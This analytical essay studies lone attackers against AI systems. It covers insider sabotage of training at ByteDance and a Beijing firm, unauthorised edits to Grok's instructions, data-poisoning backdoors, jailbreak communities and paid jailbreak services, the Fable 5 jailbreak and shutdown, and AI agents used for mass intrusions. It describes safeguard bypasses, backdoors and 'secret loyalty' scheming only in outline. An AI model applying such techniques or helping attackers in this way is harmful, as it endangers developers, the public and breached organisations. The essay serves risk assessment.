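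These figures help in judging what kind of anger matters. Most of the saboteurs were employees or former employees who felt that their own company had treated them badly, rather than activists, pranksters or people working for a competitor. The figures don't show that grievance drives most insider crime, because Keeney and colleagues left out cases in which the main motive was money or the theft of information. They studied people who wanted to do damage, and such people are likely to be angry about something.

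Fifty-nine percent of the saboteurs had already left their employer when they attacked. Almost half of these had been fired, and most of the others had resigned. Only 43 percent of all the saboteurs still had authorised access. Another 26 percent had left, but the employer had forgotten to close their accounts, so they still had an insider's access. The remaining 31 percent got back in after the employer had cut off their access, sometimes with a former colleague's password.

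Eighty percent of the saboteurs had drawn attention for their conduct before the attack, typically through lateness, arguments or poor work, and in almost all of these cases somebody at the workplace had noticed. Like the warning signs of theft, such conduct is too common among honest employees to identify a saboteur in advance. Somebody else knew about the person's plans or activities in only 31 percent of cases. About twice that share of lone terrorists told family or friends what they intended.

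Few of the attacks were subtle. Although 86 percent of the saboteurs had technical jobs, 61 percent used only fairly simple methods, and most attacks were discovered because a system behaved oddly or stopped working. This is partly because the researchers found their cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, which would not include sabotage that passed for an ordinary fault. The findings therefore apply mainly to angry people who didn't mind if their employer noticed, or even wanted that.

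The recent case of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter follows the same pattern. The twin brothers worked for a contractor that handled data for dozens of US federal agencies, even though both had admitted to computer crimes in 2015 and gone to prison for them. The contractor dismissed them on 18 February 2025. According to the indictment that followed in December, it had closed Sohaib's account but not Muneeb's, and within minutes Muneeb began deleting databases of government information, about 96 in all. Some held records of freedom-of-information requests and sensitive investigative files. Prosecutors say he also asked an AI tool how to hide the evidence.

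Because there were two of them, this is a borderline example of a lone attack, but the deletions themselves needed only one working account.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known sabotage of AI training took place at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Tian Keyu, a student, had interned there since 2021 on a team that developed technology for the company's commercial products. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. According to iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an internal notice that November accused him of writing and altering code to attack the team's model training in June and July. The notice said he did it because he was angry about how the team allocated its resources.

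In October 2024, Fortune (2024) described Chinese social media posts that alleged up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance confirmed the interference but said claims of more than 8,000 affected chips and losses above $10 million were seriously exaggerated, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). It also said the interference had affected a research project but no official projects or other business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). A company that wants to look secure has reason to play down the damage, but ByteDance's lawsuit gives its denial some support. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), and a company that could prove a loss of $10 million would have had little reason to ask for so much less.

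ByteDance at first left the matter to Tian's university. People at the company told iFeng that ByteDance sued because Tian kept denying responsibility, blamed other interns and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him. Besides the 8 million yuan, the company wanted 20,000 yuan for its expenses and a public apology. A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case on 25 November 2024. Nine days later, a paper with Tian as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

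The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000, for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Tian also forfeited his wages, but these may be included in the 500,000 yuan, which he says equals three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs. He has accepted the award, but ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

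That month Tian admitted on a podcast that he had disrupted another intern's training jobs about five times in ten days, using a program that an AI model had helped him write. He said that the other intern had been taking computing power and stopping other people's jobs, that complaints to the person in charge had achieved nothing, and that he stepped in as one of the longest-serving interns. He denied wanting the computing power for himself.

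Within a day, former colleagues published a long statement that contradicted him. They say the sabotage lasted from March until 30 July 2024 and affected at least two projects, including a video model strategically important to the company. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) stresses that this is one side's account and that Tian had not yet responded to the details. Some of the colleagues signed their names, and iFeng established that two of them were lead authors on the video project, which put them close to the events but also meant that their own work had suffered.

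The period in ByteDance's notice, up to two months, falls between the two versions. The colleagues have the better argument about the motive. They say the first project to suffer used no more than about 100 chips, at a time when the team was not yet competing for computing power on a large scale. Huxiu adds that the sabotage left chips running uselessly, which would not have helped the colleagues Tian says he was defending. Neither point is decisive, because angry people don't always choose a method that serves their cause.

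If the colleagues are right, the case also shows that one intern can sabotage a team's work for nearly five months while the damage passes for ordinary faults. The team spent much of May to July rerunning jobs and reading logs, unable to tell whether the trouble came from the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. Tian attended some of the meetings about it. The colleagues say that one of them found strange changes on a single machine by chance, and that the login records showed only one visitor besides its owner. By their account, the team identified a suspect within a day or two of learning that somebody was responsible.

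### Deleted models in Beijing

A less famous case led to a much heavier penalty. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports what it calls Beijing's first criminal case over the sabotage of AI models. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a department that made short dramas with AI. His company moved the department's data to new servers and told the staff they no longer had permission to use the old ones. In September 2024, Wang logged in to the old servers with a password that still worked, started deleting the files of a department that developed AI games, and went home.

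The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before the company's technicians traced it to Wang's computer. It affected about 89 terabytes of data, including several models the company had developed and the material used to train them, and stopped all the games department's development projects. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay the company just over 204,000 yuan. His appeal failed in June 2026.

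Sina gives no motive, so the case isn't evidence for or against the link between sabotage and grievance. The case does show that destroying an AI project's work takes little skill. Wang was an engineer, but so are most people with an account on such servers. He used access that the company should have revoked, as happened in a quarter of the American cases.

Wang went to prison and Tian did not, even though the loss the court recognised in Wang's case was less than half of what Tian has to pay. The main legal difference is that Wang faced a criminal charge, while ByteDance sued Tian in a civil court. The kind of damage may also have mattered, because a company can count deleted files more easily than it can show which training failures a saboteur caused and how much they cost.

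### Changes to a live model

An employee can also change how a released model behaves without touching its weights. In 2025 xAI twice blamed individual employees for changes to the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok. In February, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

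The second change was more conspicuous. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on Musk's social network, X. xAI said that somebody had bypassed the usual review in the early morning and changed the chatbot's instructions to make it give a specific answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

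In both cases, the only evidence that one person was responsible is xAI's own account. The company did not name the person behind the May change or explain the motive, and blaming an employee was convenient because Musk had made similar claims about South Africa. The February change may not have been sabotage, because the employee could have believed it would please the company. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed a faulty update of its own, so that episode is not evidence about lone employees.

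If xAI's account is accurate, one person changed what a chatbot told a very large audience without needing expertise in training models. The effect was brief because the answers were so strange that users noticed within hours. A change that made a chatbot slightly less cautious about one subject would have attracted less attention. Publishing the chatbot's instructions lets outsiders look for changes to them, but it doesn't let outsiders check the filters or weights.

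### Poisoned data from outside

Outsiders can try to sabotage a model indirectly by planting harmful material online for developers to collect, which is a form of data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. This surprised many people, who had assumed that a poisoner needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If the number stays roughly constant, larger models are no harder to poison, even though developers train them on much more data.

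The experiments don't show that one person could do the same to a frontier model. The largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones, the backdoor only made it produce gibberish, and the researchers put the documents directly into the training data, which an outsider can't do. Banerjee and Aarne call data poisoning "spray and pray" because the poisoner doesn't know whether the material will pass the developer's filters or have the intended effect.

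They also estimate how much a filter would help. If it caught 99.9 percent of the poisoned material, the poisoner would need a thousand times as much, or 250,000 documents instead of 250. They emphasise that this is still only about 0.0003 percent of a frontier model's training data. That is a fair point if the poisoner is a state, but 250,000 documents is a lot for one person to place where a developer will find them, and publishing so much related material makes it more likely that somebody will notice.

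Nevertheless, an individual carried out the one real attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek then used to train its model R1. Users could exploit the text to get past R1's safeguards. This account comes from an article that Pliny co-wrote, so it deserves some caution. The practical harm was also small, since R1 is an open-weight model that anyone could already retrain. But Pliny apparently changed a major developer's model without breaking into anything, which no other outsider is known to have done.

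### How likely is an attempt?

Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* is the most direct public attempt to rank who might tamper with a frontier model. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from "subversion", which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from political bias to backdoors to "secret loyalties", where a model would scheme for somebody without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They rate terrorist groups as moderately likely to try but less likely than a state to succeed. They leave out financially motivated criminals, who could earn more from ransomware or stolen weights.

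The ratings are verbal judgements with no percentages or time period, so they can't be compared with the estimates for theft. The argument for ranking states first is that they have the money, the specialists, a strategic motive and a history of sabotaging industrial equipment. This is convincing for a well-hidden backdoor, which is difficult to plant and valuable mainly to somebody with a long-term plan, but less so for simple damage. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that states are unlikely to put great resources into degrading models at present, because AI is not yet central to weapons.

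Publicly known cases suggest that simple damage is most likely to come from insiders. ByteDance and the Beijing company were each harmed by one of their own employees, as was xAI if its explanation is true. States are better at hiding their involvement, so the public record probably overstates the share of attacks by individuals. Even so, individuals are known to have tampered with AI models, while the argument about states relies on what they have done to other kinds of target.

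The insider rating combines two effects. Severe penalties deter some insiders from trying an attack, while access and knowledge make those who do try more likely to succeed. A single rating hides the difference between them. The penalties may deter fewer people than the paper assumes, since Keeney and colleagues found that 85 percent of the saboteurs they studied had not considered how severe the consequences might be. This evidence is limited, however, because the study could not include employees who considered the consequences and decided against sabotage.

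The rating also fits lone attackers poorly. It includes employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service and leaves out attacks on the equipment and software used for training. The paper treats such attacks as plausible but outside its scope, although the ByteDance case was largely of this kind. "Moderately likely" is therefore probably too low for an angry employee who disrupts a project and too high for one who plants a backdoor without help. The paper gives no rating for lone outsiders, although Pliny is an example of one.

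Motive is another reason to expect disruption more often than backdoors. An employee who wants revenge on a manager gets it when the project fails. A backdoor might take months to reach the public, and if it works as intended, the manager never finds out. A backdoor makes more sense for someone with a political cause or someone who wants lasting influence over what a model does.

Banerjee and Aarne worry about senior executives because a chief executive can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, and might one day be tempted to make a very powerful model loyal to one person. They thought the models of the time were not yet capable of such scheming but might be soon. An executive would still need engineers to do much of the work, and any of them could object or tell others. But if the engineers believed the order was legitimate, they would have no reason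 to report it.

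## Who makes jailbreaks, and what happens when one gets out?

Jailbreaking is the only attack on AI models that people openly practise as a hobby. Jailbreakers don't need to know how to program, because they attack the model by writing to it in ordinary language. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes an experiment by other researchers in which 92 people tried to jailbreak AI models. People with no training in computing succeeded, although those who considered themselves knowledgeable about jailbreaking tended to do better.

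### The people who post jailbreaks

In December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who made AI models misbehave on purpose. They first approached the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The 28 included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

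The jailbreakers Inie and colleagues studied acted mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and to some extent because they worried about the harm AI might do. Inie and colleagues call the activity "limit-seeking" and non-malicious. The Dutch hackers in earlier surveys also named curiosity and challenge far more often than money.

The claim that jailbreakers mean no harm is less well supported than the claim that they are curious, because of how the researchers found them. Someone who jailbreaks a model to write malware has little reason to post about it, and even less to join a recorded video call that lasted nearly an hour on average. The researchers' definition of the activity also included sharing the results with peers to benefit model development and public knowledge, which excludes most malicious users. One of the interviewees later helped analyse the interviews.

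Even a random sample of 28 would have been too small to rule out a dangerous minority. If one in ten jailbreakers had criminal aims, there would be a 5 percent chance (0.9^28) that the sample included none of them. The study is therefore good evidence about people who make and publish jailbreaks, but provides little evidence about people who use them.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Anything Now*, tracked jailbreak prompts instead of interviewing their makers. They collected 1,405 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 131 communities of jailbreakers. Only 28 accounts (coincidentally the same as the number of interviewees) kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Sharing gradually moved from discussion forums to websites that collect prompts, where visitors can copy one without talking to anybody.

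The five most effective prompts worked about 95 percent of the time against the two OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, and the oldest of these prompts had been online for more than 240 days. Those success rates are out of date, since developers have replaced the models and added new defences. A few persistent people did much of the work and many others could use the results, and that division of labour is probably more lasting.

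### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, who apparently poisoned DeepSeek's training data, is also the best-known jailbreaker. Pliny posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o four hours after OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024).

Some of the reasons Pliny gave in the interview were personal: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." A new jailbreak felt like a victory over all the researchers and resources on the other side. Other reasons were ideological. Pliny believed that guardrails are mostly futile, wanted information to be free, and hoped that removing AI's "chains" would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

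Money seems to matter less to Pliny, though it isn't irrelevant. In 2024 Pliny did contract work that included testing AI models for weaknesses, and a reputation for jailbreaking presumably helps attract such work. But according to the notes for *Jailbreaking AGI*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Pliny later sat out a $30,000 challenge from Anthropic after a dispute that included a demand for the company to publish the data, and Pliny and an associate have turned down work for large companies.

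An attacker who wants status would hide their legal name but publicize their attacks, and Pliny does both. The podcast even disguised Pliny's voice. All of this evidence comes from Pliny's own statements to sympathetic interviewers, but the public record of jailbreaks supports it, because someone seeking profit would have sold the jailbreaks instead of publishing them. However, Pliny doesn't publish every jailbreak and withheld one in July 2026.

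AI companies have mostly tolerated Pliny, who told VentureBeat in 2024 that they had sent warnings but never a ban. Pliny calls public jailbreaking a service to developers because it shows them what to fix. This is partly true, since Inie and colleagues report that developers consulted the early public collections of jailbreaks. But until OpenAI blocked the GPT-4o prompt, anyone could paste it into ChatGPT, including people with worse intentions than Pliny's.

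In 2023 Pliny started a Discord community where jailbreakers share strategies, and Latent Space put its membership at 40,000 in December 2025. Most members presumably give each other only advice and encouragement. Pliny also leads a smaller collective called BT6, which vets recruits for skill and integrity. A jailbreak that BT6 members develop together is the work of a group, even if only Pliny becomes famous for it.

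### Services that sell unrestricted AI

Other people get around safeguards for money. Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to AI services with the restrictions removed. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and a few months later named four of them, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* that members used customers' login details that were exposed online to get into AI accounts, altered what the services would do, and resold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities and other banned material.

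Microsoft divides the Storm-2139 network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. Its diagram shows only two creators. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a service with more than 3,500 users, but the figure may be exaggerated, because the lawyers received several such emails from suspected members trying to blame each other. Storm-2139 was too large to count as a lone attacker, though its two creators might have counted if they had done no more than put their tools online for anyone to use.

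One person can apparently build a similar product in a few months. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a seller called Trim, whose posts Cato Networks, a security company, had followed through its research unit, Cato CTRL. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum explaining how to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude. By 21 June, Trim was marketing a finished product to the same audience.

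The product, AI Pentest Checker, scans websites for weaknesses and writes a report on them. It combines a jailbroken Claude model with a Chinese model, GLM-5, and 14 ordinary scanning programs. Many companies pay for legitimate tests like this, but a criminal could use the report to choose how to break in. Trim said the Claude access cost $4 from a reseller on Telegram. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and named partners who would help make money from the product, so the business may no longer belong to one person. The main evidence that the product works is advertising by Trim, who has reason to exaggerate.

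Luciferus is a different kind of service, because its customers don't need a jailbreak. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found it advertised on a hacking forum on 24 August 2026. The seller promised a chatbot without moral or ethical restrictions for $35 to $75 a month, although the service's website listed prices from $22 to about $47. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a program for controlling somebody else's computer, and it produced the code. The researchers did not run it to see whether it worked.

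The seller claims to have built the model, but Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it is a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, a skilled customer could set it up without paying the seller for a subscription. Nobody has established whether the seller works alone.

### Why distribution matters more than discovery

The harm from a jailbreak depends less on the finder's own plans than on how many people get it and how long it works.

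A finder's good intentions may do little to limit the harm once a jailbreak is public. In a hypothetical case, a criminal finds a jailbreak, tells nobody and uses it every day for a year, which makes 365 days of harmful use. If a well-meaning hobbyist posts the same jailbreak and 10,000 people use it daily until the developer blocks it three days later, that makes 30,000 days of use. If only 1 percent of those people have harmful plans, they account for 300 days of use, almost as many as the criminal.

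Publicity also shortens the time a jailbreak works, because developers can read the same forums. Their response times have varied widely. Some of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected survived for months. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that no developer had ever fully blocked one of Pliny's jailbreaks, and that prompts that seemed to have stopped working usually needed only a few more attempts or a small change of wording. When Anthropic fixed a weakness in its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said the new filter blocked that technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

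A persistent user may still get past a filter that blocks 99 percent of attempts. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks a request once will probably block it again. Triggering the filter 99 times also gives the developer a good reason to look at the user's account. And Anthropic said that any answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Most of the audience for a public jailbreak are casual users who copy a prompt and give up when it fails, and a repair of this kind should stop them.

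A paid service can reach many people with less publicity. Its customers never need to see the prompt, so they can't post it for the developer to find. When the prompt stops working, the seller can replace it for everyone at once. A quiet seller with a few hundred customers could therefore cause more harm than a hobbyist whose post is widely read for three days. Sellers still have to advertise, which is how security researchers noticed Trim and Luciferus.

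### What a jailbreak adds to what people already have

A jailbreak does little damage if people can already get the same help elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Markovic points out that a service built on such a model lasts longer than one built on jailbreaks, because developers can block jailbreaks. Trim's tutorial recommended other models, including GLM-5, for requests that Claude still refused.

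Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, part of a method the company is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. "Capability gain" is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. "Breadth" is the number of different harmful tasks it works for. "Ease of weaponization" is how little effort a person needs to turn it into an attack, and "discoverability" is how easily somebody can get hold of it.

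It makes more sense to multiply capability gain by the other scores than to add them, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do does little harm however many people have it. Pliny's jailbreak of GPT-4o, for example, was public and required only copying and pasting, so it would have scored high on ease and discoverability. But what it unlocked included explicit song lyrics and attempts to diagnose patients from X-ray images, which added little to what an attacker could do.

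By this standard, jailbreaking a year-old model usually adds little for someone with technical skill, who could use an open-weight model instead. It may add more for people without that skill. Storm-2139's customers paid for altered commercial services even though anyone could download open-weight image models at the time. They may have wanted better pictures or just a service that needed no setup. This advantage of jailbreaks should shrink too as services like Luciferus sell the same convenience with open-weight models.

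The exception is a model far ahead of every open-weight model. A universal jailbreak for it would give the public abilities that no downloadable model has, perhaps for several months. Anthropic believed it had such a model in June 2026.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, to help them find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Anthropic said the underlying model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5 needed safeguards strong enough to stop the public from using those abilities.

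In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards. Their most important product was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. Anthropic set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a person who got past the classifiers would usually reach only the harmless material in this "safety margin" and not the dangerous abilities. CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, reported that the company had Fable 5 tested for 1,000 hours and that the testers found no universal jailbreak.

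Pliny soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak and that it considered all the jailbreaks reported so far minor. Pliny's claim did not cause the events that followed.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were also testing Fable 5. They found a way to make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

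This version comes from two people familiar with Amazon, and other accounts suggest the warning was less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. A source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) said Jassy was not the only technology executive to raise concerns that week.

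The next day, 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning that the government saw a threat to national security. Shortly after 5 p.m. Washington time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter that imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed government approval to let any foreign national use either model.

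American export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by ten that evening it had switched off both models for everyone. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to stop access to an AI model that the public was already using.

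Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique Amazon had found. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, but has not said by how much. Users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before the shutdown, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

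Even a very accurate filter mostly blocks honest people when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model receives ten million programming requests a day and 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others would block 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 honest ones. The honest users would still get an answer from an older model, so the harm to each would be small. But many of them would be programmers trying to fix the kind of flaw that attackers look for.

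Katie Moussouris, a security expert and the founder of Luta Security, considers this a bad trade-off. She argues that software flaws remain even when a model's guardrails make them harder to find, and that "trigger-happy" guardrails hinder defenders while their adversaries carry on. Her argument is strongest for flaws that attackers can find with other tools. If only the restricted model could find a flaw, the guardrails would also delay attackers.

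According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak behind the order and reported it privately. The jailbreak with the largest known consequences so far was therefore not the work of a lone attacker.

### Was the order proportionate?

Much of the case for the order rests on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Officials who believed it had good reason to worry about a hole in those safeguards, and they could not be sure within a few hours that a narrow bypass would stay narrow. They could restore access to a model later, but they could not undo an attack on a bank or a power grid. Nolan reports that an official told Axios no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached.

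The administration also says it tried to avoid the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes comments to Politico in which other officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of pleading with the company. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic had only 90 minutes, though both could be true if the deadline came at the end of a long day of calls.

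Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that people could get the same results from other models. It said that hundreds of millions of people used the product, and that withdrawing models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every frontier developer. No developer knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so a rule that any jailbreak is grounds for withdrawal would ban every leading model.

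Anthropic later tested its argument and reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of code that showed how to exploit a flaw. On Anthropic's own scale, the capability gain was close to zero. Anthropic had more to lose than anyone, so its tests deserve some suspicion, but the other models were already in use, and officials who had Amazon's report could have run the same comparison.

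Many security experts also objected that the order hurt defenders. Dozens of them, including Moussouris, signed an open letter to Lutnick asking him to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. Moussouris argued that security improves when defenders find the same flaws as attackers and fix them faster, which requires the best tools. The order had taken Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it for this, even though the jailbreak concerned only Fable 5's safeguards.

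The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over limits on the military use of its models. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether national security or the administration's hostility to the company had motivated the order. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute.

A less personal explanation also concerned who had access to Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos after the government had approved 111. One was a South Korean telephone company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's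 jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that officials had never mentioned Chinese access in their talks.

If officials mainly wanted to control who could use Mythos, restricting exports made some sense, and the jailbreak mostly gave them an opportunity to do it. As a response to the jailbreak itself, the order was disproportionate, because Amazon's finding gave attackers almost nothing new and Anthropic could have trained a better filter while the model stayed available. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for AI systems the public uses online.

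Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that the order could also discourage AI developers from telling the government about their models. Similarly, researchers who find a jailbreak might hesitate to report it privately if doing so could lead to millions of people losing a product.

The shutdown gives lone attackers with a grudge against an AI company, or against AI in general, a new incentive, because it suggests that one narrow jailbreak can take a leading model offline. Even a jailbreak that isn't dangerous could do this if it alarmed officials, who have no agreed way to judge its severity. A common severity scale would make this tactic less likely to work, provided that governments accept the scores and don't suspect developers of understating their own failures.

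## Does AI assistance turn a single person into a serious attacker?

RAND classifies attackers largely by how many people an operation has, how long they work and how much they can spend. This makes sense as long as skilled labour is scarce, but AI agents (models that run programs and work through long tasks with little supervision) could make it much less scarce. One person directing dozens of agents would still rank as a lone professional by headcount and budget, even if their attacks looked like those of a crime syndicate.

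Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that AI has already closed the gap in labour and tools between individuals and well-funded states. Investigators used to infer a sophisticated organisation from a sophisticated attack, but Anthropic no longer considers that inference reliable. The company warns that these cases are the most notable it found and not typical misuse.

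A lone attacker who uses AI agents instead of human accomplices may also avoid the risk that someone reveals the plan. But if the agents run on a commercial model, its developer can see the attacker's requests.

Some advantages of a team are harder to replace. Using an AI agent doesn't give a lone attacker an employee's login, a buyer for stolen weights or the chips to run them on.

### One operator, many victims

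The first well-known case dates from the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand ransoms from organisations that included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The agent did much of the breaking in and read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay.

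This criminal was probably not a beginner, because they had given the agent written instructions about their preferred methods. Anthropic thinks such attacks would have been slower and harder for an individual without AI, but still possible. It banned the accounts and built new detection tools, but reports no arrest.

The clearest example of a lone attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report is a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks that spring. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. They took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up people connected with the political movement they opposed. Anthropic says one person built the entire search engine, which would once have taken a team of programmers.

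A South Korean case comes closest to a comparison of the same hacker with and without AI. In October 2026, Seoul police announced the arrest of seven people accused of stealing more than 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organisations over 13 months. Police say one of them, a 32-year-old man, did the hacking. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that he started using AI agents at the end of August and broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days.

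That leaves about 30 victims in the preceding year, or two and a half a month, compared with about 41 a month with AI. The sixteenfold increase probably overstates the effect of AI, because he also had another year of practice and may have moved on to easier targets. Even a quarter of that increase would be large. The police said that attacks on this scale used to take a group of hackers.

He had carried out simulated attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022, though his degree was in art and sport and he told investigators that he had learned from YouTube videos and blogs. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) adds that the group demanded a total of 360 million won, a few hundred thousand dollars, from 38 of the victims. The case is good evidence that AI lets a competent hacker do much more. It is weaker evidence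 about beginners, and he wasn't a lone attacker, since he had six alleged accomplices.

The case with the most victims involves a Chinese-speaking hacker whom nobody has publicly identified. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that in about three weeks, from 25 September 2026, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100 companies. The hacker gave them fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions about tactics. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours, so 100 of them would take 2,300 hours, more than a year of 40-hour weeks. The AI models cost roughly $5,000, or $50 per victim.

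RAND's class for lone professional attackers assumes a budget of up to $10,000 and several weeks of work. This hacker stayed within those limits while doing more work than one person could do alone. But the damage was smaller than the number of victims suggests. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that the hacker reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. About 11 in 12 targets resisted the attacks, at least until mid-October.

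Beginners can also succeed. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an amateur who breached 14 companies even though he gave the agents vague instructions and left serious flaws in his own work.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives some statistical support to the idea that skill matters less than it did. It scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, on a scale that combines the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. A user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

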